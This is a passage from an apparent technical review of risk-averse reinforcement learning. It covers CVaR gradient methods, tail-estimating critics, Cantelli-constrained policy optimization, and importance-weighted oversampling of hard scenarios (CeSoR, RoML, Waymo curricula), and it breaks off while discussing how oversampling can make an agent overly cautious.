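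The method was tested on Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robots. On four navigation tasks, the trained agents had zero cost in their last ten evaluation episodes, compared with 38 to 207 for unconstrained PPO. Their reward was lower than PPO's on the button-pressing task (2.6 against 24.3) but higher on a box-pushing task (2.4 against 0.9). Because PPO ignored cost, these results don't show whether a constraint on mean cost would have done as well. The method is also slow, because each update to t and λ needs a nearly optimal policy for their current values.

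A more basic problem is that this method takes the tail over single time steps instead of episodes. A per-step constraint therefore doesn't distinguish a few disastrous episodes from many episodes with small violations, if both add up to the same number of bad steps. Suppose one agent has a violation in every step of one episode in a hundred, and another has one violation in every episode. With 100 steps per episode, 1% of steps are violations for both agents, so their per-step CVaR is the same. But at α = 0.1, the episode-level CVaR is 10 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

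### Learning only from the worst episodes

A simpler approach sets t to the cutoff observed in each batch. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor published this estimate of the CVaR gradient in 2015, and Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as the standard method. Run N episodes, find the cutoff q of the worst αN, and compute

gradient of CVaR ≈ (1/αN) × sum over the worst αN episodes of (C − q) × (gradient of the log-probability of the episode's actions)

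A step against this gradient makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's cost exceeds the cutoff. Most of the papers below apply this method to low reward instead of high cost, which only flips the signs.

The method has three problems, and the most obvious is that it wastes data. With N = 400 and α = 0.05, the gradient estimate uses 20 episodes and discards the other 380. Its variance is about 1/α times that of a gradient estimate for the mean, so it needs about twenty times as many episodes for the same precision.

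The usual way to reduce gradient noise is to train a critic, a second network that predicts the cost still to come from each state. Training subtracts this prediction from the actual cost, so an episode counts as bad only if it went worse than expected. This doesn't bias the gradient when the objective is a mean. The probabilities of all episodes add up to 1, so an update that makes some episodes more likely makes others less likely by the same total, and any constant subtracted from every cost cancels out.

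Subtracting a critic's predicted cost from each episode's cost biases the gradient of a tail constraint. An update can push episodes out of the current worst tenth, so their total probability is not fixed, and only the cutoff q, the lowest cost in that tenth, can be subtracted without bias. Suppose the worst tenth of episodes cost between 10 and 30, and the critic predicts 20. An episode that cost 12 cost 8 less than predicted, so the update makes its actions more likely, although it was one of the worst in the batch. Tamar and colleagues showed that the resulting gradient can point in the opposite direction from the true one. Designers have had to either accept noisy gradients or use a critic and accept the bias.

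### Blindness to success

The third problem is that the update uses only the worst episodes, and a good strategy may never appear among them. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues call this blindness to success and demonstrate it in a guarded maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. The long path has no guard, so it is better for the worst 5% of episodes, although the short path is better on average.

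The agent learned neither path when it was trained with the standard method on the worst 5% of episodes. During training it took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these episodes went well, so none of them was ever in the bottom 5%. In most updates, the agent wandered without reaching the guard or the target in all of the worst episodes, and each scored exactly −32. The cutoff was therefore −32 too, so each episode's distance from it was 0, which made the gradient 0.

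Such a plateau is very hard to leave. If a share β of episodes ties for the worst outcome, and β is larger than α, the probability of any learning signal within n updates is at most

n × exp( −N(β − α)² / (2β(1 − β)) )

With 20% of episodes tied, α = 0.05 and 400 episodes per batch, the bound stays below one in a million even after a million updates. Larger batches make the problem worse, because the sampled cutoff is then less likely to land outside the tie by chance.

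A constrained agent with a separate reward is partly protected, since the reward term in the Lagrangian uses every episode. The cost term can still go flat, even with a natural choice of cost, such as 1 for an episode with a collision and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent collides in 20% of episodes. At α = 0.1, the worst tenth of episodes all contain collisions, so CVaR is 1. If the collision rate drops to 15%, CVaR is still 1, so the cost term doesn't reflect the improvement.

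The remedy is to start with α = 1, the ordinary mean, and lower it gradually. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues lower α linearly and reach the target after 80% of training. In the collision example, CVaR at α = 0.5 is 0.4, and it falls as soon as collisions become rarer.

In the maze, though, lowering α was not enough. Training now included the successful episodes on the long path, but while α was high the agent also learned to prefer the short path, and it kept taking it. It switched to the long path only when lowering α was combined with a sampler that made the guard appear more often and impose larger penalties during training. Starting from a policy trained on the mean failed for the same reason. Gradually lowering α gets an agent off a plateau, but doesn't reliably lead it to the right policy.

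### When the tail is over scenarios

The trouble with critics disappears if the tail consists of scenarios instead of episodes. Greenberg and colleagues prove this in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* for agents that adapt to the scenario they find themselves in. Their basic procedure is short:

1. Draw N scenarios and run several episodes in each.
2. Average the results within each scenario and pick out the αN worst scenarios.
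3. Give all the episodes from those scenarios, good and bad, to any standard training algorithm.

By the theorem, the resulting gradient is correct whatever baseline the algorithm subtracts. An agent's policy affects how well it drives on ice but not how often ice occurs, so changing the policy doesn't change the probability of a given set of scenarios. Within each scenario, the episode probabilities add up to 1, so the baseline cancels as it does for a mean. The set of worst scenarios can change during training, but a scenario just entering the tail has the same average result as the one it replaces, so the swap doesn't affect the gradient.

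This also reduces blindness to success, because the update now includes good episodes from hard scenarios. If the agent sometimes handles ice well, the update reinforces what it did in those episodes.

The proof assumes that the ranking uses each scenario's true average. In their experiments, Greenberg and colleagues ran each scenario only once per update, and in the control tasks each run lasted two consecutive episodes. With so little data, a scenario can land in the tail through bad luck, which probably brings back some of the bias that the theorem rules out.

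The basic procedure still discards most of the data, which can make its gradient too noisy to be useful even when it is unbiased. It failed on every version of a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run. When the scenarios differed in body mass, its average return over the worst 5% was 38, compared with 1,072 for the same algorithm without a tail objective. Greenberg and colleagues suspect that the smaller effective batch was the cause, since more training didn't help. RoML, their variant that oversamples hard scenarios instead of discarding easy ones, reached 1,259.

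### Why a tail doesn't break down into steps

The expected total cost from a state is the expected cost of the next step plus the expected total from the state that follows. The best action therefore depends only on the current state, and a critic can learn efficiently from single steps without waiting for the end of an episode. CVaR does not break down step by step in this way.

Suppose a trip has two legs. The first has a cost of 20 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. On the second, the vehicle can take the main road, which always has a cost of 3, or a shortcut, which has a cost of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

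| Choice on the second leg | CVaR of the whole trip, α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- |
| Always the main road | 13 |
| Always the shortcut | 15.5 |
| Shortcut after a bad first leg, main road after a good one | 12 |

After a bad first leg, the trip is in the worst tenth whatever happens next, so only the mean of the remaining cost matters, and the shortcut has the lower mean. After a good first leg, a mishap on the shortcut could put the trip into the worst tenth, so the main road is better. The best policy therefore has to take into account how the first leg went. An agent that considers only the remaining leg always takes the main road, because its CVaR is 3 and the shortcut's is 10, and the CVaR for the whole trip is then 13.

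The fix is to add the accumulated cost to the state. In a second family of algorithms, Chow and Ghavamzadeh start a counter at t, subtract each cost as it occurs, and at the end of the episode add a penalty of λ/α for every unit the counter is below zero. For a fixed t, this is an ordinary expected cost over all episodes, so an ordinary critic is valid again. But the penalty arrives only at the end of the episode, which gives the critic little to learn from along the way.

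Many practical methods omit the counter and use a policy that depends only on the current state. This makes CVaR one unit worse in the example, and there is no general limit on how much worse it can be in other problems.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds a quantile gradient to the usual CVaR gradient. This doesn't change the goal, because CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. Unlike CVaR, quantiles can be computed step by step. The agent starts with a target, such as the total reward it should exceed in 90% of episodes. After each step, it subtracts the reward it just received and looks up which quantile at the new state matches the remainder. A critic can learn these quantiles from all episodes, including good ones.

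The experiments used only 20 episodes per update, of which the plain CVaR gradient uses two to four. In a maze similar to the guarded one, the plain method failed, while the combined method quickly settled on the safe path in all ten runs. In a moon-landing task with random rewards on the right side of the ground, only the combined method, among those tested, learned to land on the left almost every time. These are small tasks built so that the cautious choice is easy to recognise, and they have no separate cost or budget. It is not yet known whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point.

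### Critics that estimate the tail

Another family of methods trains a critic to predict the spread of future costs as well as their mean. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, use one network for the mean and another for the variance, and treat the future cost as normally distributed. CVaR then has a closed form:

CVaR ≈ mean + k × standard deviation

The factor k depends only on α. It is 1.75 at α = 0.1 and 2.67 at α = 0.01. The estimate replaces the expected cost in the Lagrangian. The algorithm can reuse old experience, unlike methods that learn only from the latest batch.

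Safety costs are rarely normally distributed, since most episodes have low costs and a few have very high ones. The three earlier policies show how much this can matter. The last column gives the Cantelli bound, a cautious alternative that also needs only the mean and standard deviation.

| Policy and tail level | True CVaR | Normal estimate | Cantelli bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast, α = 0.1 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 12.9 |
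| Measured, α = 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Slow, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Fast, α = 0.01 | 40 | 11.6 | 40.8 |
| Measured, α = 0.01 | 15 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Slow, α = 0.01 | 5 | 1.8 | 5.2 |

The normal estimate is quite accurate at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, which a designer would choose for more safety, it is less than a third of the true CVaR for the fast and measured policies. Under this estimate, the measured policy would meet a budget of 5, though its true CVaR is 15.

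WCSAC has a second weakness that a better estimate wouldn't fix. It applies the constraint to the future cost from each state the agent visits and ignores the cost already accumulated in the episode. In the two-leg trip, an agent that reasons this way always picks the main road.

Later versions drop the assumption that future cost is normally distributed. Their critic predicts quantiles of the cost and averages those in the tail, so it can represent a rare large cost. The far quantiles are the hardest to learn because few episodes reach them. If the critic overestimates the cost of a route, the error can persist because the agent avoids the route and never collects the data that would correct it.

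*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents an algorithm called ORAC, which trains several critics and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. While collecting experience, the agent favours actions whose reward might be high and whose tail cost might be low, given that uncertainty. The preference for low cost weakens when the optimistic cost estimate is under budget and strengthens when it is over. The agent's final policy comes from the normal WCSAC updates.

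WCSAC and ORAC were tested in a guarded maze with a cost budget of 5 and α = 0.05. The short path costs 2, or 20 if the guard is there, and the long path always costs 4. When the guard is present 15% of the time, the short path has a mean cost of 4.7, which satisfies a mean constraint, but its CVaR of 20 exceeds the budget. In this setting, WCSAC found the long path in 60% of runs and ORAC found it in all of them. When the guard was present 10% of the time, WCSAC found it in 30% of runs and ORAC in 80%. Each figure comes from ten runs, and the designers had placed a small bonus along the long path because early agents didn't explore it enough.

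On Safety-Gymnasium, the reward differences between ORAC and WCSAC were mostly smaller than the variation between runs. This suggests that optimistic exploration helps mainly when a safe strategy is hard to find. Optimistic exploration also involves taking more risks during training, and ORAC does not guarantee safety until training ends.

### Limiting each update

Under a Lagrangian method, the policy may exceed the budget for many updates in a row while λ is still too small. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the multiplier. It restricts each update to a trust region, the set of policies close to the current one. CPO uses the current policy's data to predict the reward and cost of policies in this region, then picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within budget. These predictions, called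 surrogates, are accurate for small policy changes, which limits how far one update can exceed the budget.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend this to tails with a method they call Canary. Its goal is to keep the probability of exceeding the budget at or below α. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Cantelli's inequality guarantees this if

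μ + σ × √(1/α − 1) ≤ d

The left side is the bound in the table above. It equals the largest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and standard deviation can have, so a policy that satisfies the inequality also satisfies the CVaR constraint. However, the inequality can also rule out policies that meet the CVaR constraint. At α = 0.1 and a budget of 5, it rules out the measured policy, whose bound is 5.2 although its CVaR is only 3.3. That leaves the slow policy, which earns less than half the reward.

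Computing the variance requires the mean of C², which can be written as a sum over steps. If the cost so far is y and the next step adds cost c, the square grows by (y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc. Canary assigns this increase to each step and adds y to the state, so an ordinary critic can learn the total.

The Cantelli bound is more conservative than CVaR, but its estimates are much steadier. The relative variance of a CVaR estimate from N episodes grows like 1/(αN) as α shrinks. For the Cantelli bound, it is about 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with nonzero cost. If nearly every episode has a nonzero cost, α can shrink without making the Cantelli estimate noisier.

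Tangri and Calliess trained agents on three tasks with α = 0.02, using 30 runs per method. They counted a run as safe if at most 2% of episodes in the second half of training exceeded the budget. CVaR-CPO, the strongest of their comparison methods, combines a trust region with a quantile-type critic for CVaR.

| Task | Safe runs, Canary | Safe runs, CVaR-CPO | Reward, Canary | Reward, CVaR-CPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
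| Walking robot with a limited battery | 100% | 0% | 81 | 123 |
| Navigation around hazards | 87% | 87% | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Crossing a frozen lake | 87% | 53% | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Canary was at least as reliable as CVaR-CPO on every task but earned 28% to 38% less reward. On the walking task, CVaR-CPO exceeded the budget in 3.8% of episodes. A policy whose CVaR at α = 0.02 is within budget can exceed the budget in at most 2% of episodes, so CVaR-CPO violated its constraint, and part of its extra reward came from doing so.

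The optimisation explains less of Canary's success than the table suggests. On the walking and navigation tasks, every run ended with the Cantelli inequality violated. The agents mostly stayed safe because the inequality is loose enough to leave some margin even when violated, but in those runs it guarantees nothing about CVaR. The trust-region guarantee didn't apply either, because its limit on overshooting grows without bound as the discount on future costs disappears, and the experiments used no discount.

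The steadiness also depends on the kind of cost. A robot draws on its battery in every episode, so f is close to 1. If collisions are the only cost and happen in 3% of episodes, f is 0.03 and the Cantelli estimate is nearly as noisy as the CVaR estimate at α = 0.02.

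## How can hard scenarios be oversampled without misstating the cost?

CVaR estimates are noisy because few episodes reach the tail. If 1,000 episodes of the vehicle example are drawn from the reference distribution P, only about 10 use the extreme scenario, and those 10 account for almost half of the measured policy's CVaR. In a simulator, the designer can run the extreme scenario more often. The average cost then overstates the cost under P, but weighting each episode corrects this.

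### Weighting the mean and the tail

Suppose a sampler draws ordinary, hard and extreme scenarios 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. An episode's importance weight is the probability of its scenario under P divided by the probability of that scenario under the sampler.

| Scenario | Cost | Probability under P | Probability under the sampler | Weight | Episodes in 1,000 | Their total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
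| Ordinary | 0.3 | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 500 | 900 |
| Hard | 2 | 9% | 30% | 0.3 | 300 | 90 |
| Extreme | 15 | 1% | 20% | 0.05 | 200 | 10 |

The raw average cost of these episodes is 3.75, over six times the true mean of 0.60. To see why the weights fix this, write the mean under P as a sum and multiply and divide each term by the sampler's probability qᵢ:

E_P[C] = Σ pᵢcᵢ = Σ qᵢ × (pᵢ/qᵢ) × cᵢ = E_Q[wC]

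The average of the weighted costs therefore estimates the mean under P, which here is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 15 = 0.60. The only condition is that the sampler must give nonzero probability to every scenario that has nonzero probability under P, as Tamar and colleagues state in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014).

The same step works for CVaR, because the threshold formula contains only an ordinary expected value once t is fixed:

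CVaR = min over t of [ t + E_Q[w(C − t)⁺] / α ]

At α = 0.1 and t = 1, the weighted estimate is 1 + (0.3 × 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 14)/0.1 = 3.3, which is the correct value. Without weights, the worst tenth of the sampled episodes would all be extreme. The estimated CVaR would then be 15, three times the budget of 5, even though the policy satisfies that budget.

Ranking also works if we add up weights instead of counting episodes. The extreme and hard episodes have a total weight of 100, a tenth of 1,000, so together they are the worst tenth under P. It helps to start from the costly end because the total weight there varies less. A batch could easily contain 516 ordinary episodes instead of 500, which would shift their total weight by 29, while the total weight of the hard and extreme episodes typically varies by only about 4. *An Integrated Approach to Importance Sampling and Machine Learning*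 (2024) instead defines a weighted quantile by starting from the lowest outcome.

With t fixed at 1, the typical error of a CVaR estimate from 1,000 episodes is 0.45 under P and 0.085 under the sampler. Matching the sampler's precision with draws from P would take about 28,000 episodes. The sampler's advantage would be smaller if costs also varied within each scenario, as they do in practice.

### When a few weights dominate

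Oversampling can also make an estimate worse. A more aggressive sampler might draw the ordinary scenario 1% of the time, the hard one 49% and the extreme one 50%. An ordinary episode then has a weight of 90, and about ten of them have to represent 90% of P. The typical error of the estimated mean is 0.084, compared with 0.048 if the designer had drawn from P.

The estimate gets much worse if something unusual happens in one of those ten episodes. Suppose one ordinary trip in 10,000 ends in a collision that costs 50. Such collisions add less than 0.005 to the true mean, but a single one among the 1,000 episodes adds 90 × 50/1,000 = 4.5 to the estimate.

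The usual warning sign is a low effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would give the same precision. For 1,000 episodes, it is 607 with the first sampler and 12 with the aggressive one. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) compares the problem of very uneven weights to a poll in which a few votes count as thousands. The textbook's example is estimating the mean of a standard normal variable given that it is above 5. Only about 3 of 10 million draws are expected to be above 5, so the effective sample size is about 3.

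Effective sample size is of limited use because it doesn't depend on the costs. The aggressive sampler estimates the CVaR with a typical error of only 0.017, provided there are no freak collisions, because ordinary trips fall below the threshold and their huge weights are multiplied by zero.

A sampler can also have a high effective sample size while missing a scenario entirely. One that splits its draws evenly between hard and extreme scenarios never draws the ordinary ones, which make up 90% of P, yet its effective sample size is 610, slightly higher than the first sampler's. Many programs divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes, giving what *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) calls the self-normalised estimate. Here that would give a mean cost of 3.3 instead of 0.60. Checking the average weight catches the mistake, because it should be about 1 and is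 0.1 here.

### Keeping some draws from the reference distribution

A simple safeguard is to keep drawing a share ν of the scenarios from P itself. A scenario then has probability νp + (1 − ν)q in the resulting mixture, and its weight is p divided by that sum. The sum is at least νp, so no weight can exceed 1/ν. Hesterberg (1995) pointed out this bound in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*.

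With ν = 0.2, the aggressive sampler's largest weight falls from 90 to 4.8, and its effective sample size rises from 12 to 231. The freak collision now adds 0.24 to the estimated mean instead of 4.5. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) analyses a similar safeguard for samplers learned from data, as they usually are in training.

The cap holds only if each weight has the whole mixture in its denominator, as in the formula that *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) gives for combining several samplers. Giving the draws from P a weight of 1 and dividing by q alone for the rest still produces a correct average, but an ordinary episode from the aggressive sampler keeps its weight of 90.

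Another option is to clip the weights to a fixed range, such as 1/5 to 5, which bounds them but introduces bias. For the first sampler, clipping would raise the extreme scenario's weight from 0.05 to 0.2. The estimated mean would rise from 0.60 to 1.05 and the estimated CVaR from 3.3 to about 7, so the measured policy would wrongly fail the constraint. Weights computed against the mixture don't introduce this bias.

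### A sampler that follows the agent

So far, somebody has chosen the sampler by hand. That requires knowing which scenarios are hard, and the answer changes as the agent learns. Two algorithms adjust the sampler automatically during training. CeSoR is the full method of Greenberg, Chow and colleagues, which combines a sampler with the gradual lowering of α. RoML, by Greenberg and colleagues, does the same job for agents that adapt to their scenario. Both use the cross-entropy method, a technique for simulating rare events. The sampler has a few adjustable parameters, such as the average intensity of rain, and each round of training updates them:

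1. **Draw.** Take a share ν of the scenarios from P and the rest from the current sampler.
2. **Run.** Let the agent act in each scenario and record the result.
3. **Reweight.** Use the weights to find the cutoff for the worst fraction α under P. RoML uses the whole batch for this, while CeSoR uses only the draws from P.
4. **Select.** Take every episode beyond the cutoff, or the worst share β of the batch if that is more. Both methods usually set β to 0.2.
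5. **Refit.** Choose the parameters that best fit the selected scenarios, counting each by its weight. For many samplers, this just means taking a weighted average.

The refit brings the sampler as close to the worst fraction α of P as its family of distributions allows. Closeness here means low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

In the vehicle example, let α = 0.1, β = 0.2 and ν = 0, with 1,000 episodes per round and small random differences in cost to break ties. The sampler starts at P, so the worst 200 episodes are 10 extreme, 90 hard and 100 ordinary. After refitting to these, the sampler draws 5% extreme, 45% hard and 50% ordinary scenarios. The next batch contains 50 extreme and 450 hard episodes, each with a weight of 0.2. Their weights sum to 100, a tenth of the 1,000 episodes, so they are the worst tenth under P. Refitting to these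 500 episodes gives the target mix of 10% extreme and 90% hard scenarios.

The share β matters most when α is small. At α = 0.01, a batch of 400 initially has about four tail episodes, too few for a stable fit, so the sampler approaches the tail in stages. *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (Deo and Murthy, 2021) presents a related method that uses less rare samples to learn how the extreme ones are concentrated, without requiring knowledge of how the loss is computed.

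The example also shows why ν should not be 0. After two rounds, the sampler no longer draws ordinary scenarios, so the training data would not show if a later update made the agent dangerous on ordinary trips. With ν = 0.2, about 180 of every 1,000 episodes would still be ordinary.

Each of those 180 episodes has a weight of 5 when the weight is computed against the mixture, so together they correctly represent 90% of P. If each had a weight of 1, the worst tenth of P would appear to make up 36% of it. CeSoR and RoML both use this simpler weighting, and CeSoR also clips its weights to between 1/5 and 5. Their samplers avoid the worst of the problem because they never rule out any scenario completely, but a sampler that makes a scenario extremely rare can still cause nearly the same error.

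The sampler's target distribution changes as the agent improves. In the guarded maze, once the agent had learned the long path, the guard no longer affected the results, and the sampler drifted back towards the original distribution P.

### How many episodes it saves

The standard CVaR gradient uses only the worst αN of N episodes. If the sampler draws exactly from the worst fraction α of P, each scenario there is drawn 1/α times as often and has a weight of α. All N episodes then contribute to the gradient. Both papers prove that the gradient's variance falls to at most α times what it was, provided the cutoff is accurate. At α = 0.05, that is at least a twentyfold reduction, enough to cancel the loss of data from using only the worst episodes.

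Estimates of the CVaR improve in the same way. For the measured policy, with t = 1, the variance per episode is 200 under P and 15 if the sampler draws only from the worst tenth. The hand-picked mix of 50%, 30% and 20% lowers it to 7 because it favours the extreme scenario within the tail. Matching the tail is therefore a good target for the sampler, but not the best one for measurement.

The saving is smaller in practice because the sampler only approximates the tail. The cutoff can also be inaccurate. CeSoR usually draws 80 of its 400 episodes from P. At α = 0.01, the cutoff is just the worst result among those 80, because 1% of 80 is less than one episode.

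### What the agent is trained to do

Both algorithms use weights to update the sampler, but only CeSoR also uses them to update the policy. CeSoR's sampler therefore affects how noisy the gradient is without changing the quantity it estimates, apart from the effect of clipping.

RoML passes the whole batch, unweighted, to an existing training algorithm, so the agent learns to do well on average over whatever mix the sampler produces. If that mix is exactly the worst fraction α of P, the average is the CVaR. Keeping some draws from P changes the objective. With ν = 0.2, it would be 20% mean and 80% CVaR, or 2.76 for the measured policy instead of 3.3. If the sampler concentrates on a few extreme scenarios, the objective can become harsher than the CVaR. So α guides the sampler but doesn't exactly determine what the agent optimises.

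This is acceptable when the aim is only a more robust agent, and it makes RoML easy to add to existing software. It is a bigger problem when the agent must stay within a budget, a constraint neither algorithm has. With unweighted episodes from the first sampler, a Lagrangian method would compute a CVaR of 15 for the measured policy and keep raising λ, even though the true CVaR is within budget. Oversampling without weights can also change which policy is best.

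To keep the original problem, a designer can multiply each episode's whole score by its weight:

w × ( reward − λ(C − t)⁺/α )

The reward must be weighted too, because the goal is a high average reward under P. The cost term is most precise when the sampler draws from the tail, but the reward term needs many ordinary episodes. Drawing a sizable share of scenarios from P is a reasonable compromise.

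### CeSoR in driving and server allocation

Greenberg, Chow and colleagues tested CeSoR on two tasks besides the maze, both with α = 0.01. In the first, a car has to follow an erratic leader closely for 30 seconds without hitting it. The leader chooses a new action 20 times per episode and brakes hard with probability 0.2% each time, so about 4% of episodes contain an emergency stop. The sampler can change the probabilities of the leader's actions, and learned to produce more turns and emergency stops.

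CeSoR's average cost over the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than the comparison methods'. Its agent kept a safer distance and avoided the rare collisions that the agent trained on the mean had. The standard tail method did worse than training on the mean, even by the tail measure.

This task also shows how weights can grow. The scenario is a sequence of 20 actions, so its weight is a product of 20 ratios. If each ratio is 1.1, the weight is about 6.7, above CeSoR's limit of 5.

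In the second task, the agent rents servers to handle user requests. A sudden peak in demand occurs about once in 72 one-hour episodes. The agent trained on the mean normally kept four servers, which left it exposed to peaks, while the standard tail method kept eight at all times. CeSoR kept five and added more when demand rose. Compared with training on the mean, CeSoR had a 44% lower tail cost and a 7% higher average cost. Its tail cost was also 17% lower than the standard tail method's, and its average cost was 33% lower.

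These gains are large, but the sampler may not account for all of them, because CeSoR also lowers α gradually. Only the maze experiments tested the two parts separately, and in them neither part worked without the other.

### RoML on simulated robots

Greenberg and colleagues tested RoML on 12 sets of scenarios for a running cheetah, a walking humanoid and a walking ant. The scenarios differed in target speed or location, body mass, or several physical properties at once. They ran RoML on top of VariBAD, an existing algorithm for adaptive agents, in all 12 sets, and on top of PEARL, another such algorithm, in the six cheetah sets. Each of the 18 comparisons used α = 0.05, 30 training runs and 1,000 test scenarios. RoML kept the original algorithm's settings and took no noticeable extra time.

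It improved the average return over the worst 5% of scenarios in all 18 comparisons, and the mean return in 5. The size of the effect varied a lot:

| Robot and what varies | Base algorithm | Worst 5%, base | Worst 5%, RoML | Mean, base | Mean, RoML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah, mass | VariBAD | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| Humanoid, mass | VariBAD | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
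| Ant, mass, head size and damping | VariBAD | 1,365 | 1,368 | 1,476 | 1,472 |
| Cheetah, mass, head size and damping | PEARL | 800 | 808 | 1,655 | 1,437 |

In the first row, the agent gains 17% in the tail and loses nothing on average. In the last row, it loses 13% of its mean return for a 1% gain in the tail, which few designers would want. The agent did better in all 18 comparisons, but in three of them the gain was smaller than the typical variation between training runs, so that count overstates the strength of the effect.

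Besides plain tail filtering, which failed on every cheetah set, Greenberg and colleagues tried a naive adversarial sampler. It ran 100 scenarios at the start of training and used only the worst five from then on. It did about as well as ordinary VariBAD on one of four cheetah sets and worse on the other three. In the worst of these, it scored 1,340, against 1,536 for VariBAD and 1,697 for RoML. Five scenarios are few to train on, and how hard they are for an untrained agent is probably a poor predictor of how hard they will be later. RoML's sampler sometimes stayed close to P until the agent had learned the basics.

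Newer samplers have beaten RoML on some of its own tests. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) connects choosing difficult tasks to minimising CVaR over tasks. *Fast and Robust* (2025) introduced a sampler called PDTS and compared it with RoML on two of RoML's scenario sets, using PEARL as the base algorithm for both methods. PDTS had the higher average return over the worst 5%.

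### Predicting difficulty from driving records

RoML has to run the agent to find out which scenarios are hard. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) at the self-driving company Waymo predicted this in advance in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*. They had over 14,000 hours of recorded driving, cut into more than 5 million ten-second segments, most of them uneventful. Using simulations of earlier driving software on other recordings, they trained a model to predict whether a segment would lead to a collision or near miss. They then used the model's scores to choose training data for a new agent.

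The agent learned mainly by imitating recorded drivers, so this was not reinforcement learning with a cost budget. But it was tested on a random sample of segments, so the results describe performance on their natural mix. In the results below, "any failure" means a collision, leaving the road or leaving the route.

| Training data | Collisions | Any failure | Route progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
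| Random 10% of segments | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Hardest 10% only | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Gradual shift towards hard segments | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
| Oversampling by current loss, no weights | 1.06% | 2.88% | 81.2% |
| Oversampling by current loss, full weights | 1.99% | 3.93% | 82.3% |

Oversampling hard segments reduced collisions even on the natural mix. More data did not help much, since an agent trained on all the segments still had a collision rate of 1.46%. Training only on the hardest tenth made the agent leave the road or the route more often on easy segments. Starting with the natural mix and gradually shifting toward hard segments largely avoided this.

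The last two rows compare training with and without importance weights, using a sampler that favoured groups of segments on which the agent currently had a high loss. This sampler gave better results than random sampling when training was unweighted, but clearly worse results with full weights. A milder version of the sampler showed the same pattern, with collision rates of 1.32% without weights and 1.63% with them.

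Noise probably explains much of this. The stronger sampler took at least 75% of its segments from the hardest tenth of the data, so the effective sample size with full weights was at most 31% of the actual number. The weights also restored the natural mix as the training objective, removing the extra emphasis on hard segments. One variant whose weights deviated slightly from the exact correction did well, with a collision rate of 1.16%.

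A designer can reasonably train without importance weights if that produces a better agent, but estimating the agent's cost still requires either those weights or new episodes drawn from P.

### What the sampler needs

Oversampling requires control over the scenarios, which is easy in a simulator and sometimes possible outside one, for example by choosing the roads and hours for test drives. But the sampler can't influence chance events within a scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out on an icy road. To oversample such events, the designer has to include them in the definition of the scenario, as CeSoR does with the actions of the leading car.

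The weights also require a known P. If the extreme scenario really makes up 3% of trips instead of 1%, and the ordinary one 88%, both the weights and the estimates are wrong. The designer can reweight the same episodes for a different P without running new ones. For the measured policy, the new weights are 1.76, 0.3 and 0.15. They raise the mean to 0.89 and the CVaR to 5.9, which is over the budget. This check is worth repeating for several plausible versions of P.

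Finally, the sampler needs a family of distributions that can represent the hard scenarios. In the cheetah tasks, RoML used a beta distribution with one parameter for each physical property. This distribution can shift towards light or heavy bodies but can't concentrate on both at once. A rough fit is often good enough. In the server task, CeSoR's sampler couldn't ensure a peak in every episode without producing several peaks in some, but the agent still improved.

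Combinations of conditions are harder to oversample. Suppose a vehicle has trouble only on wet roads at dusk, and the sampler controls rain and time of day separately. If it raises the probabilities of rain and dusk to 80% each, 64% of its episodes have both, but another 32% have only one and are easy. A sampler with a separate parameter for wet roads at dusk would avoid this waste, but the designer would have to suspect that combination beforehand.

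## When does oversampling hard scenarios make the agent too cautious?

Oversampling can distort an agent's behaviour as well as its cost estimates. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car on roads that are occasionally icy, with ice that is hard to spot in advance. A sampler that looks for hard scenarios will choose icy roads often. The agent then learns that any stretch of road may well be icy and drives slowly even in fair weather.

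The underlying problem has been called curriculum-induced covariate shift. A curriculum is a procedure for choosing training scenarios, and covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs in training and those in use. The mismatch changes the best action only when the agent can't tell which scenario it is in.

### How scenario frequencies affect the best action

Suppose a vehicle can drive fast or slowly. Fast driving earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 100 on ice and 0 on a dry road. Slow driving earns a reward of 6 and never has a cost. Training scores each trip by its reward minus its cost. If the probability of ice is b, fast driving scores 10 − 100b on average, so it is better than slow driving when b is below 4%.

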